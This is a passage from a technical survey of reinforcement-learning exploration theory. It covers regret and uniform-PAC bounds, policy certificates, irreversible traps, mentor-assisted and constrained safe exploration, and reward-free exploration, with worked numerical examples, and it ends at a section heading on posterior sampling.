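A good regret bound follows as well. Suppose that for every ε at most B/ε² episodes have a gap above ε, and sort the episodes from the largest gap to the smallest. The nth largest gap can be at most √(B/n), since otherwise too many episodes would exceed that threshold. Adding these up gives

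$$\text{Regret}(K)\le\sum_{n=1}^{K}\sqrt{\frac{B}{n}}\le 2\sqrt{BK}$$

The same sum appears in the UCRL2 proof. The bound holds with high probability, and the impossibility result for expected regret still applies.

The algorithm that achieves this is UBEV, which is optimistic but uses a different error bar:

$$\varphi(n)=\sqrt{\frac{2\ln\ln\max(n,e)+\ln(18SAH/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here n is the number of times the agent has taken an action in a given state at a given step of the episode. UBEV counts each step separately because the transition probabilities may change from step to step. After every episode, it replans backwards from the last step. At step h, it adds φ to the estimated reward and (H − h)φ to the estimated value of the next state, since H − h is the most reward the agent can still collect after that step. It caps both sums at their largest possible values.

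The error bar depends only on how many times the agent has tried the action, so it does not widen while the agent neglects the action. It includes a double logarithm because it must hold for an unlimited number of tries. The law of the iterated logarithm, which describes how far a running average strays over an endless sequence, shows that no error bar can shrink at a faster rate and hold at every sample size. The double logarithm widens the error bar only slightly, since ln ln n rises from 2.6 to 3.3 between a million and a trillion tries, while ln n rises from 13.8 to 27.6. In the simulations on random environments, UBEV learned much faster than a version of UCBVI that differs from it mainly in this respect.

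For ε below 1/(S²A), UBEV has at most on the order of SAH⁴/ε² bad episodes, up to logarithmic factors. Dann and colleagues also prove that no PAC bound in this setting can be better than order SAH³/ε². For any algorithm and any small ε, there is an environment where the algorithm still has a fixed chance of not having found a policy within ε of the best after that many episodes. The theorem doesn't give the constant.

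Unlike a lower bound on regret, this lower bound concerns the severity of mistakes. Halving the threshold ε quadruples the number of episodes the agent needs in the worst case. But neither this number nor UBEV's own limit depends on how long the agent runs. Bad episodes can keep accumulating under a regret bound, but they need not once the number of episodes worse than ε has a fixed bound. Later researchers have extended uniform-PAC guarantees to larger classes of models.

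### Bad choices that come late

A uniform-PAC bound limits the number of bad episodes but not when they happen, so one could still come after a billion good ones. *Uniform Last-Iterate Guarantee for Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines a guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the gap in every episode k is at most F(k), where F eventually falls as k grows. The best possible rate is about 1/√k. An agent that achieves it is also uniform-PAC, because a gap of at most c/√k can exceed ε only in the first c²/ε² episodes.

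Optimistic algorithms do not achieve this. An optimistic agent whose error bars use the usual logarithm of time keeps returning to bad options forever, so no such F exists. Liu and colleagues also study lil'UCB, a bandit algorithm whose error bars use a double logarithm like UBEV's. It eventually stops taking bad options, but they prove that at some late step t it can still take one whose gap is of order t^(−1/4). At step 100 million, t^(−1/4) is 0.01, while 1/√t is 0.0001.

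A simplified version shows why. Let one option always pay 0.6 and the other always pay 0.5, and let the error bar after n tries have a half-width of 2/√n. After 399 tries of the worse option, the top of its error bar is at 0.600125. The top of the better option's bar falls with every try and drops below 0.600125 after about 255 million tries. The agent then takes the worse option for the last time, because after 400 tries the top of that option's bar is exactly 0.6, and the top of the better option's bar always stays above 0.6. The agent's total regret is only 40 units of reward, even though it makes its last mistake after about 255 million steps.

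An agent can avoid this by permanently eliminating an option once the data show that it is worse than another. Liu and colleagues prove that standard elimination algorithms for bandits reach the 1/√t rate. They expect optimistic algorithms to have lower regret at first, and elimination algorithms to overtake them once all the inferior options are gone. But an agent that wrongly eliminates the best option never finds out, and this is again the rare failure that makes sublinear expected regret impossible.

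The results against optimism are for bandits, although Liu and colleagues state that the lil'UCB result covers any error bar of a similar form. For episodic MDPs, they give an elimination algorithm with a gap of order √(S³AH⁵/k), up to logarithms. It first explores wherever its model is most uncertain, ignoring the real rewards, then estimates the value of every remaining policy and drops the poor ones. But it must first list all A^(SH) policies, which is 2⁶⁰, or about 10¹⁸, for six states, two actions and ten steps.

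### Warnings before an episode

Optimistic agents may still choose badly late in training, so it would help to know in advance when they might. The agent observes only its rewards, not its gap. *Policy Certificates* (Dann, Li and colleagues, 2019) has the agent output two things before each episode: an interval for the expected reward of the policy it is about to use, and an upper bound on that policy's gap. With probability at least 1 − δ, all of these certificates are correct at once.

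The ORLC algorithm uses its own planning to bound how much worse its policy can be than the best one. It computes an optimistic value by adding a bonus for uncertainty at each step, as UBEV does, and a pessimistic value for the same policy by subtracting the bonus. The best policy can't be worth more than the optimistic value, and the agent's policy can't be worth less than the pessimistic one, so if the two values are 8.2 and 6.9, the agent's policy falls short of the best by at most 1.3.

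An agent could make its certificates true by always announcing the largest possible gap, so the definition also requires them to improve. For ORLC, the number of episodes with a certificate above ε is at most of order

$$\frac{SAH^2}{\varepsilon^2}+\frac{S^2AH^3}{\varepsilon}$$

up to logarithms, for every ε. The gap never exceeds the certificate, so this is also a uniform-PAC bound. For small ε it matches the known lower bound of order SAH²/ε². Both are lower than the corresponding figures for UBEV partly because ORLC's environment keeps the same transition probabilities at every step of an episode.

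The pessimistic values also make the agent learn faster. An optimistic planner's bonus depends on how far its value for the next state might be from the true value. Earlier algorithms estimated this error indirectly, but ORLC computes it as the difference between its optimistic and pessimistic values.

Dann and colleagues tested the certificates with a second algorithm, for environments that vary with background information such as a customer's details. The simulation had ten states, 40 actions and five steps per episode, and the mix of backgrounds changed abruptly after two million episodes. The agent's gap and its certificates both jumped after the change, and the correlation between them was 0.94 over the whole run. This algorithm's guarantee is weaker because it limits only the sum of the certificates, so large ones can recur forever.

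A person can step in when a certificate is too high, for example by choosing the treatment themselves. But cancelling the episode loses the data that would have lowered the next certificate. Because the certificate covers only the expected reward and the environment is random, a patient can still do badly under a policy with a certified gap of nearly zero.

### The chance of very large regret

Most regret theorems give a single bound that holds with probability 1 − δ, and they don't limit how large the regret can be when that bound fails. *Tail Distribution of Regret in Optimistic Reinforcement Learning* (Khodadadian and Moharrami, 2025) bounds the probability that regret exceeds any given level, for a version of UCBVI. The theorem requires g > 0, where g is the smallest expected loss, over all states and steps, from taking one suboptimal action and acting optimally afterwards.

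Their agent explores more than usual. At a given step of the episode, the bonus for an action with n tries is the number of remaining steps times √((0.35S + b)/n). The exploration budget b is μK^α, where μ is positive and α lies between 0 and 1. For an agent that knows K in advance, the probability that its regret reaches x is at most

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{3\,(x-H-m)^2}{4H(H+1)(2H+1)K}\right)+SAHK\,e^{-2b},\qquad m=\frac{128\,H^3SA\,(0.35S+b)}{g}$$

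for x above H + m. The first term covers ordinary luck and falls quickly as x moves away from m. The second is the chance that the error bars fail at some point. It doesn't fall as x rises, because an agent whose error bars have failed may follow a bad policy in every remaining episode.

With six states, two actions, ten steps, g = 0.1 and 100 million episodes, keeping the second term at one in a hundred requires b to be about 13.9. This makes m about 246 million, or 2.5 per episode out of a possible 10. Reducing the term to one in a trillion requires b to be about 25.4, which raises m to about 422 million, or 4.2 per episode. Random variation adds only a few million in either case. Making the failure ten billion times rarer therefore less than doubles the regret bound, although the bound is already high.

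A larger setting of α makes the second term vanish faster as K grows, but it also makes the bound on expected regret, which scales like K^α, grow faster. Earlier bounds that depend on the gap grow only like ln K. Khodadadian and Moharrami cite a related finding by Fan and Glynn that bandit algorithms tuned for the lowest possible expected regret can have a high probability of extremely large regret. A second version of Khodadadian and Moharrami's algorithm doesn't need to know K, and its bound keeps falling at high levels of regret, roughly like exp(−(x/H)^α).

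The theorem assumes that no episode can add more than H to the regret, because each episode starts from the same initial state, whatever happened in the last one.

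## What if a mistake cannot be undone?

Every bound so far applies to a setting where the agent can recover from a mistake, either because the environment resets after each episode or, for UCRL2, because the diameter is finite.

Suppose a robot starts at one end of a bridge, where staying gives a reward of 0.5 per step. Crossing takes one step and also gives 0.5, but the bridge then collapses and the robot cannot return. On the far side, every action gives the same reward forever. That reward is 0 in one possible environment, which makes the far side a trap, and 1 in the other. The robot cannot tell the two environments apart until it has crossed.

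Let N be the number of steps the robot spends on the near side, including the crossing. Then

$$\text{regret with the trap}=\frac{T-N}{2},\qquad \text{regret without it}=\frac{N-1}{2}$$

The two regrets always add up to (T − 1)/2. The robot has to choose N without knowing which environment it is in, so in one of them its expected regret is at least (T − 1)/4, which is linear in T. Over 10,000 steps, the robot loses about 5,000 if it crosses at once and the far side is a trap, or if it never crosses and the far side is not a trap. If it tosses a coin at the start to decide whether to cross, it loses about 2,500 on average in either environment.

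An optimistic agent crosses at once, because its confidence set still contains the model in which the far side gives a reward of 1. Once trapped, the robot can no longer use the data from its mistake. With a reset every ten steps, each crossing into the trap would lose the robot only 4.5 in reward, and it would eventually stop crossing.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) calls a similar example the "Heaven or Hell" problem. One of two actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent cannot know in advance which is which. No algorithm can guarantee a good result without a further assumption.

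### States the agent can never reach

The diameter can be infinite even when every mistake can be undone, if the list of states includes some that the agent can never reach. This often happens when a designer lists every combination of several variables' values. In a standard taxi simulation, the agent cannot reach 100 of the 500 states from any starting position. *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric, 2018) shows that unreachable states are enough to make UCRL2's regret grow linearly. UCRL2's planner gives the unseen states the maximum reward and some small chance of being reachable, so the agent keeps looking for them.

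Their algorithm, TUCRL, temporarily ignores such transitions. Once the agent has tried an action in a state more than about √(t/SA) times by step t, the planner assumes that the action cannot lead from there to a state the agent has never visited. With six states and two actions, this takes about 290 tries at step one million and 2,900 at step 100 million. Because the threshold rises, the planner occasionally allows these transitions again. The regret is of order D√(ΓSAT), up to logarithms and a lower-order term, where D, S and Γ now refer only to the states the agent can reach. In the taxi simulation, with error bars only a hundredth of their prescribed width, TUCRL learned while UCRL2's regret kept growing linearly.

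TUCRL does not solve the bridge problem, because its theorem assumes that the agent can return to its starting state from every state it can reach, which excludes traps.

Even without traps, an infinite diameter rules out the logarithmic regret that UCRL2 and Boone's algorithm achieve in a fixed environment. Fruit and colleagues prove this with a two-state example. In the first state, one action gives a reward of 0.5, and the other gives no reward but moves the agent to the second state with probability ε. In the second state, the agent can receive a reward of 1 per step. If ε is positive, the diameter is 1/ε and the agent should keep trying to reach the second state. If ε is zero, the diameter is infinite and every attempt forgoes a reward of 0.5.

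An agent whose regret grows like ln T when ε is zero can make only about ln T tries in T steps. If ε is actually 0.01, it needs about 100 tries to succeed, and until then it sees exactly what it would see if ε were zero. It would therefore make its hundredth try only after about e¹⁰⁰, or 10⁴³, steps. Fruit and colleagues prove that, without prior knowledge, any algorithm with logarithmic regret when the diameter is infinite must, in some environments with a finite diameter, have regret that stays linear for longer than any polynomial in the diameter. TUCRL has √T regret instead and makes its hundredth try after about 40,000 steps. An agent that knows an upper bound on the bias span can avoid this trade-off, because it can ignore states that would take too long to reach.

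### Why some agents must try everything

An agent that has fallen into a trap can still be asymptotically optimal, which is a weaker standard than sublinear regret. It requires only that the agent's expected future reward approach the best achievable from wherever it now is. The robot on the wrong side of the bridge meets this standard, since no policy could do better from there. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that even this goal is dangerous if the agent must achieve it in every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate.

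The theorem assumes that the true environment is not a "heaven", where the agent's expected future reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, approaches 1. Under this assumption, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible, meaning that the agent stops getting recognizable opportunities to cause it with at least some fixed probability. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent is eventually either destroyed or unable to destroy itself, and Cohen and colleagues call an agent in the second state incapacitated.

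The proof starts with an agent that tries some risky course of action exactly n times and then never again, although it keeps getting the chance. A second environment is identical to the real one except that try n + 1 leads to the maximum reward forever. The agent never makes that try, so it observes and does the same things in both environments. But in the second environment it keeps passing up permanent maximum reward, so it is not asymptotically optimal there. An asymptotically optimal agent must therefore try, infinitely often, every course of action it keeps getting the chance to try. If each try has a one in a thousand chance of destroying it, its chance of surviving 10,000 tries is about 1 in 22,000.

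One can reject the theorem's premises. The agent could live in a "heaven", but Cohen and colleagues point out that the known asymptotically optimal agents explore in this way even there. A designer could rule out the strange second environment in advance, but this requires prior knowledge about which dangers are not worth testing. One can also accept the theorem and dispute the word "incapacitated". A fence around a cliff makes a fall inaccessible without making a robot useless, and Cohen and colleagues don't apply the word to a chess program that has no means of destroying itself. The theorem describes only the limit, so it gives no bound on how long any of this takes.

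The remaining option is to give up asymptotic optimality. A Bayesian agent, which maximizes expected reward under its current beliefs, may stop exploring when the risk no longer seems worthwhile. In an example from the paper, one action always gives a reward of 0.5, and another either starts giving 1 at some unknown step or never gives any reward. The agent starts with a probability of one half on "never" and discounts future reward by 10% per step. Trying the second action at the start raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. After a failed try at step 100, the probability of "never" is 102/103, and trying again would lower the expected value to less than 0.46. The agent therefore stops trying the second action, and never discovers the higher reward if it becomes available at step 1,000.

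### Asking a mentor

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. The more Mentee expects to learn from watching the mentor act, the more likely it is to hand over control. It needs a prior that gives some probability to the true environment and to the mentor's actual policy. In the limit, Mentee does at least as well as the mentor would from the same position, and the probability that it hands over control tends to zero. This makes exploration as safe as the mentor, but Mentee could still enter a trap while following its own plan if its model generalizes badly.

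Mentee, an agent that can hand control to a mentor, was tested on a ten-by-ten grid in which about a fifth of the cells were traps that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee handed over control on about 7% of steps. On average, it earned more than the mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps.

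We can't tell from Mentee's theorems how often it needs help. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies this directly. In its setting, the agent faces a series of inputs, and each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe. Regret is the mentor's overall probability of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's. The agent also needs to generalize, so the paper assumes that the mentor's action in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one.

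This is not enough by itself. Suppose the inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1, divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions carries no risk and the other carries an average 1 in 40,000 risk of catastrophe, and a mentor's answer in one section reveals nothing about the others. An agent that asks 1,000 questions in a million steps has to guess in at least 9,000 sections. It will choose the risky action on about 450,000 steps, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000, while the mentor always avoids it. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that any agent that asks on a vanishing share of steps has worst-case regret approaching 1, the highest possible value.

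The positive result also assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class simple enough to learn from examples. The agent predicts what the mentor would do and occasionally asks the mentor at random to improve its predictions. It also asks whenever it has never seen the mentor take the predicted action in a similar situation. The predictions limit how often the agent departs from the mentor's policy, and the similarity check limits the risk each time it does. Both the total regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks tend to zero as T grows.

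Plaut and colleagues then extended this to MDPs with traps and no resets, in the work that named the Heaven or Hell problem. A fatal error can lose all the reward in the remaining steps, so they multiply the bound on the total risk by T. The risk shrinks fast enough for the product to be sublinear in T. Ignoring constants and logarithms, as the table does, the regret and the number of questions are both of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state.

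| Dimensions of the state | Steps with a question, T = 10⁶ | Steps with a question, T = 10¹² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 10% | 1% |
| 5 | 32% | 10% |
| 10 | 53% | 28% |

A delivery robot's state has three dimensions if it consists of position and battery charge, while a robot arm's state has many more. The agent doesn't need to see any rewards, but it must know the class of possible mentor policies and measure perfectly how similar two states are. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that such a measure amounts to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has, and that the algorithm requires too much computation to run in practice.

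Regret here also compares the agent with the mentor rather than with the best policy. At the bridge, a mentor who stays put teaches the robot to stay put, and the robot's regret is zero even if the far side gives a reward of 1. According to Plaut and colleagues, Kosoy showed in 2019 that an agent can do better than its mentor if the number of states is finite and the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one.

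### Abstaining

If no mentor is available, the agent may still be able to do nothing. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2026) let the agent choose between abstaining, which always yields a reward of 0, and following an existing policy, whose reward is at most 1 but has no lower bound. The policy is known to work on one familiar input, and its average reward changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs.

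The agent abstains on all inputs further than ln T from the familiar one. Over a million steps with L = 1, no input within that distance can have an average loss of more than about 14. Inside this region the agent is optimistic. It divides the region into small cubes and follows the policy in each cube until the top of the error bar falls below zero. The regret is at most of order

$$T^{\frac{n+1}{n+2}}(\ln T)^{n+1}+T\cdot\Pr(\text{distance}\ge\ln T)$$

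for fixed L and noise. The second term is the price of caution. If the share of inputs beyond distance R is 1/R, the agent abstains on about 7% of inputs over a million steps and still on 3.6% over a trillion, even if the policy would have worked well on all of them. Liaw and Plaut also prove that if every input is at distance T, no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret.

The agent must know L and the noise level in advance, and abstaining must always be safe, which it is not for a car moving at speed. The inputs must also arrive independently of the agent's actions, so a catastrophe is a huge one-off loss rather than a trap. Liaw and Plaut leave traps for later work.

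### Pessimism about safety

Many systems have a separate measure of harm, such as the number of collisions. A constrained MDP treats this harm as a cost and requires the expected total cost of each episode to stay below a limit. Early online methods, which *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment* (2025) credits to Efroni and colleagues, keep both the regret and the total violation of the limit to order √K over K episodes. For a million episodes, that allows a total excess cost on the order of 1,000.

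To avoid violations altogether, the agent can be optimistic about reward but pessimistic about cost, and consider only policies that meet the limit even under the worst plausible model. At the start, this may rule out every policy. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (2021) therefore assumes the agent already knows a policy whose cost is strictly below the limit, and proves that, with high probability, the agent then never exceeds the limit. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) extends this to large environments with a linear structure, again with sublinear regret. Its algorithm uses the known safe policy in only a logarithmic number of episodes.

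The agent can explore more often when the safe policy's expected cost is further below the limit. Suppose the limit is 1, the safe policy costs 0.8 and an untested policy could cost up to 10. The agent can use the untested policy in about one episode in 46, chosen at random, and keep the expected cost of every episode within the limit. If the safe policy costs 0.98, the agent can use the untested policy in only about one episode in 451. A guarantee of zero violation does not rule out a catastrophe, because an episode could still have a cost of 10.

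*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to continuous systems such as robots. The agent starts with a set of policies known to be safe and repeatedly picks the one from which it expects to learn the most about the dynamics. As its uncertainty shrinks, it can show that neighbouring policies are safe too, and adds them to the set. With high probability, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode. After enough exploration, the agent's policy is within a chosen ε of the best one it could reach by expanding the set in this way. A better policy may lie beyond a region the agent can't prove safe, and the theorem doesn't bound the loss from missing it.

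The agent must know the cost function, how sharply costs and dynamics can change, and at least one safe policy. It also needs a calibrated model and a reset after every episode. The number of exploratory episodes in the theorem grows at least as fast as the sixth power of H. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) also relies on a calibrated model and a safe prior policy, but bounds regret over all of learning. Part of that regret comes from the safeguard, which can interfere even with the best safe policy.

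In simulations of a pendulum and a pole on a cart, ActSafe incurred no safety costs during ten episodes of exploration, while a version without pessimism did. However, ActSafe ended with a lower reward. For tasks with camera images, As and colleagues used neural networks, which contain no information about safety before training. They therefore let the agent collect data for 200,000 steps before requiring it to be safe, assuming that this stage is supervised and that mistakes during it do no lasting harm.

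## Which model errors does optimism find, and which does it leave?

Even when an optimistic agent can undo every mistake, its final model is usually wrong in many places, because the agent corrects an error only if some option still looks worth trying.

Suppose a robot chooses among several routes, the best of which has a true reward of 0.5 per episode, and every route's error bar contains its true reward. The top of the best route's bar is then always at least 0.5. The robot takes the route with the highest top, so it never takes a route whose bar lies entirely below 0.5.

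| Route | True value | Estimate | Top of error bar | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.85 | The robot takes it, and the data lower the estimate |
| B | 0.45 | 0.3 | 0.6 | The robot eventually tries it, and the estimate rises |
| C | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | The robot avoids it, and the estimate stays too low |
| D | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.45 | The robot avoids it, and the estimate stays too high |

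The robot tries B because the top of the best route's bar falls towards 0.5 with use and eventually drops below 0.6. The errors about C and D do no harm. Neither route can be worth more than the top of its bar, so both are worse than the best route, whatever their exact values. An agent whose bars slowly widen over time, such as UCRL2, will occasionally try C and D again.

### Why the lasting errors are pessimistic

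Control engineers studied this problem in the 1970s. As *Exploration Through Reward Biasing* (2019) recounts, Mandl analysed an agent that fits the most likely model to its data and follows that model's best policy. Borkar and Varaiya then showed that the agent can settle on a model that is accurate only for the policy it is using, which engineers call closed-loop identification.

Kumar and Becker noticed in 1982 that the remaining error has a direction. Let M be the true environment, M̂ the model the agent settles on, and π̂ the best policy under M̂. If J is average reward and J* the highest achievable average reward, then

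$$J^*(\hat M)=J(\hat\pi,\hat M)=J(\hat\pi,M)\le J^*(M)$$

The second step holds because the model is accurate for the policy in use, and the last because no policy can beat the best one. The best achievable reward under the model may therefore be lower than the true value, but it cannot be higher. Kumar and Becker's remedy, an early form of optimism, was to bias the estimate towards models with a higher achievable reward and let the bias grow more slowly than the amount of data.

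If the confidence set is valid, an optimistic agent that settles on one policy has found an optimal one. The agent's optimistic value is at least the true optimal value. As the agent follows the policy, the data bring the optimistic value down to the policy's true value. That true value is therefore at least the optimal value, and since no policy can exceed the optimal value, the two are equal.

*Optimistic World Models* (2026) describes the same pessimistic bias in agents that learn their models with deep networks. Some systems are easier to learn. According to *Logarithmic Regret for Nonlinear Control* (2025), an agent that already knows how its inputs affect a linear system may learn the rest from ordinary operation, which makes logarithmic regret possible.

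### When the confidence set is too narrow

Suppose a known route gives a reward of 0.5, while a second route gives 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise. The agent has tried the second route five times and succeeded only once, so the sample average is 0.2. After five tries, the 99% error bar from the bandit example has a half-width of 0.73. Its top would be at 0.93, which is above 0.5, so the agent would try the second route again.

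But suppose the agent's error bar has a half-width of only 0.2. Its top is at 0.4, below the known route's 0.5, so the agent takes the known route from then on. It earns 0.5 per episode, as its model predicts, so no data contradict the model. Its regret is 0.3 per episode, or 300,000 over a million episodes.

The chance of at most one success in five is about 0.7%. Averaged over all runs, the agent therefore loses at least 0.002 per episode, so its regret is still linear. Slivkins and colleagues would describe the agent as trapped by a decoy. They found that decoys trap greedy agents in almost all problems where rewards are linear in the option chosen or vary smoothly with it.

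The regret proof breaks at its first step. Write Ṽ for the optimistic value of the agent's policy π, and split the gap in two:

$$V^*-V^{\pi}=(V^*-\tilde V)+(\tilde V-V^{\pi})$$

If the set contains the true model, the first bracket is at most zero, apart from planning error, and the data shrink the second. In the example, the first bracket is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 and the second is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. The first depends on a route the agent no longer uses, so more data on the known route can't reduce it.

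UCRL2 limits this loss because, as Jaksch and colleagues prove, its set becomes ever less likely to exclude the truth. An episode that starts at step t can't last much longer than t steps, so it loses at most about t if the set has failed. With the failure probability from the regret proof, the expected loss from all such episodes is at most about

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} t\cdot\frac{\delta}{15t^6}<0.07\,\delta$$

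If the failure probability were the same at every step, this sum would grow like T² and the argument would give no useful bound.

UCRL2's bars also widen with the logarithm of time, so the agent can recover from a false exclusion. If the half-width in the example were 0.2 at step 100 and grew like √(ln t), it would reach 0.3 at about step 32,000. The top of the bar would then be back at 0.5, and the agent would soon try the second route again. By then it would have lost about 9,500.

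### Choosing the width

A wider set protects against lock-in but makes the agent spend longer on bad options. *Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) measures this trade-off in a model of online reviews. Customers arrive one at a time, read all earlier reviews and choose one of two products. Each customer gives a product with n reviews an error bar of half-width √(η/n), where η sets the level of caution.

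If η stays fixed while the number of customers grows, the chance that nobody ever chooses the better product provably stays at least of order e^(−cη) for some constant c, provided that the initial reviews don't already make the better product obvious. The result holds whether customers use the top of the error bar, the bottom or any value in between, so moderate optimism makes lock-in rarer but doesn't eliminate it.

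For customers who always use the top of the bar, Banihashem and colleagues also prove an upper bound on regret. Up to constants and a small logarithmic factor, it is

$$T\Delta\,e^{-c\eta}+\frac{\eta}{\Delta}$$

where Δ is the difference between the products. The first term is the cost of lock-in and the second is the cost of extra trials. The table sets all constants to 1, with a difference of 0.3 and a million customers.

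| Caution η | Cost of lock-in | Cost of extra trials |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110,000 | 3 |
| 5 | 2,000 | 17 |
| 11 | 5 | 37 |
| 50 | 0 | 167 |
| 200 | 0 | 667 |

The total is lowest near η = 11. Setting η far too high adds hundreds to the total, while setting it far too low adds over a hundred thousand. The best η grows like ln T, which is why standard optimistic algorithms include a logarithm of time in their error bars.

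Only some customers need to be optimistic. If a share q of them are, the second term becomes η/(qΔ), and the first stays the same because everyone can read the optimists' reviews.

Narrowing the bars until average regret is as low as possible, which is tempting in practice, risks very large regret and makes algorithms fragile. *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms* (Fan and Glynn, 2021) shows that even slightly wrong assumptions about the problem can make the regret of such algorithms grow much faster than the theory predicts. Wider bars restore robustness but require more exploration. Bars can also be too narrow because no model in the class is right, or because a neural network is overconfident.

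### What low regret leaves unchecked

Low regret is weak evidence that the model is accurate in places the agent doesn't visit. A delivery robot that has found the best corridor may have a very wrong model of the basement, as long as no plausible plan through the basement looks better. If its owner then moves the deliveries to the basement, the robot may have to learn almost from scratch.

A guarantee for one objective may also be useless for another, even with a perfect model. *No-Regret Exploration in Goal-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (Tarbouriech, Garcelon and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with two actions. One leaves the agent where it is, at a cost of 1, and the other takes it to its goal, at a cost of 3. After reaching the goal, the agent spends one step there at no cost before starting again.

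Going to the goal has an average cost of 1.5 per step, which is higher than the cost of waiting, so an agent that minimizes average cost should wait forever. UCRL2 can learn to wait and have low regret when regret is measured by average cost. But if the task is to reach the goal at the lowest total cost, its regret grows linearly, because it never arrives and each step of waiting adds to the total.

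Low regret also doesn't mean that the reward signal is right. If a faulty sensor gives the robot a reward of 1 for dropping a parcel outside the building, the best policy under that signal may be to drop every parcel there. Regret counts only the reward the agent receives, so a robot that learns to do this has almost no regret, and more data about the building won't reveal the mistake.

Low regret helps an agent find a good policy for the reward it has. If the regret after K episodes is at most C√K, a policy picked at random from those episodes has an average gap of at most C/√K. Reaching an average gap of ε therefore takes at most C²/ε² episodes. In the worst case, the best low-regret algorithms are as fast as any other method.

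In easier environments, a dedicated search can be much faster than a low-regret algorithm. In *Beyond No Regret*, Wagenmaker, Simchowitz and Jamieson (2021) prove that low-regret algorithms can't always match the best rate for a given environment, because they can't often take actions that earn little reward but reveal a lot. *Instance-optimal PAC Algorithms for Contextual Bandits* (2022) gives an example with m candidate policies in which a dedicated search needs about m ln m samples, while any algorithm with the best worst-case regret needs at least about m²/ln m. For a thousand policies, that is about 6,900 samples compared with 145,000, ignoring constants.

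### Exploring without a reward

A designer who expects the goal to change can let the agent explore first and choose the reward later. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) divides learning into two phases. The agent first runs K episodes without seeing any rewards. It then receives a reward function and must use only the data from those episodes to find a policy whose value is within about ε of optimal. The same data must be good enough for every possible reward function.

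In the first phase, their algorithm targets each state at each step in turn. It sets the reward to 1 for being in that state at that step and 0 otherwise, and uses a low-regret algorithm to learn how to get there. It then collects data with a random mix of the learned policies, taking random actions at the targets, and estimates the transition probabilities by counting the observed transitions.

The proof sets aside targets that are almost impossible to reach, defined as those that no policy reaches with probability above ε/(2SH²). There are at most SH of them, and an error at any one changes the return by at most H, so together they change the expected return by at most ε/2.

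With high probability, the resulting model predicts the value of every policy under every reward function to within ε. The agent can then plan as if the model were true. At worst, it overrates its chosen policy by ε and underrates the best one by ε, so model errors lower the value of the policy it chooses by at most 2ε. The model's transition estimates can still be badly wrong in states that are hard to reach.

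Preparing for any reward function increases the number of episodes needed by a factor of S. The agent needs an accurate estimate of the whole distribution over next states, because a later reward could depend on any part of it. The extra precision that makes the UCRL2 bound loose for a single reward is therefore necessary here.

Ridel and Cohen (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, settle the cost for environments whose transition probabilities may change from step to step within an episode. Up to constants and logarithms, an agent needs

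$$\frac{H^3S^2A}{\varepsilon^2}\ \text{ episodes for every reward, and }\ \frac{H^3SA}{\varepsilon^2}\ \text{ for one}$$

An algorithm published by Ménard and colleagues in 2021 already reached the first figure, and Ridel and Cohen prove that no algorithm can do better in the worst case. Li and colleagues proved in 2024 that if the reward will come from a small list fixed in advance, the leading term is the same as for one reward. However, their bound has a second term that dominates unless ε is very small. The table compares the bounds for six states, two actions, ten steps and ε = 0.1, again without constants and logarithms.

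| Possible rewards | Algorithm | Leading term | Second term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | Jin and colleagues | 720 million | 260 billion |
| Any | Ménard and colleagues | 7.2 million | none listed |
| Any | Ridel and Cohen | 7.2 million | 7.2 million |
| Small list | Li and colleagues | 1.2 million | 210 billion |
| Small list | Ridel and Cohen | 1.2 million | 7.2 million |

Later algorithms explore without a list of targets. *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020) adapts UCRL to reduce the error in the estimated value of any policy under any reward. *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) uses the agent's own uncertainty as the reward during exploration, so the agent seeks out the states and actions it is most uncertain about.

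When exploration ends, the agent can no longer collect data to correct its overestimates of how good a plan is. Ridel and Cohen's planner therefore subtracts a penalty for uncertainty instead of adding a bonus.

Reward-free exploration would let the robot's owner fix the faulty parcel sensor and compute a new policy without new trials. But during exploration the robot has no reason to avoid a route that destroys parcels. If it can easily reach that route, the guarantee requires it to take it often enough to learn what happens.

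## What does posterior sampling promise, and averaged over what?

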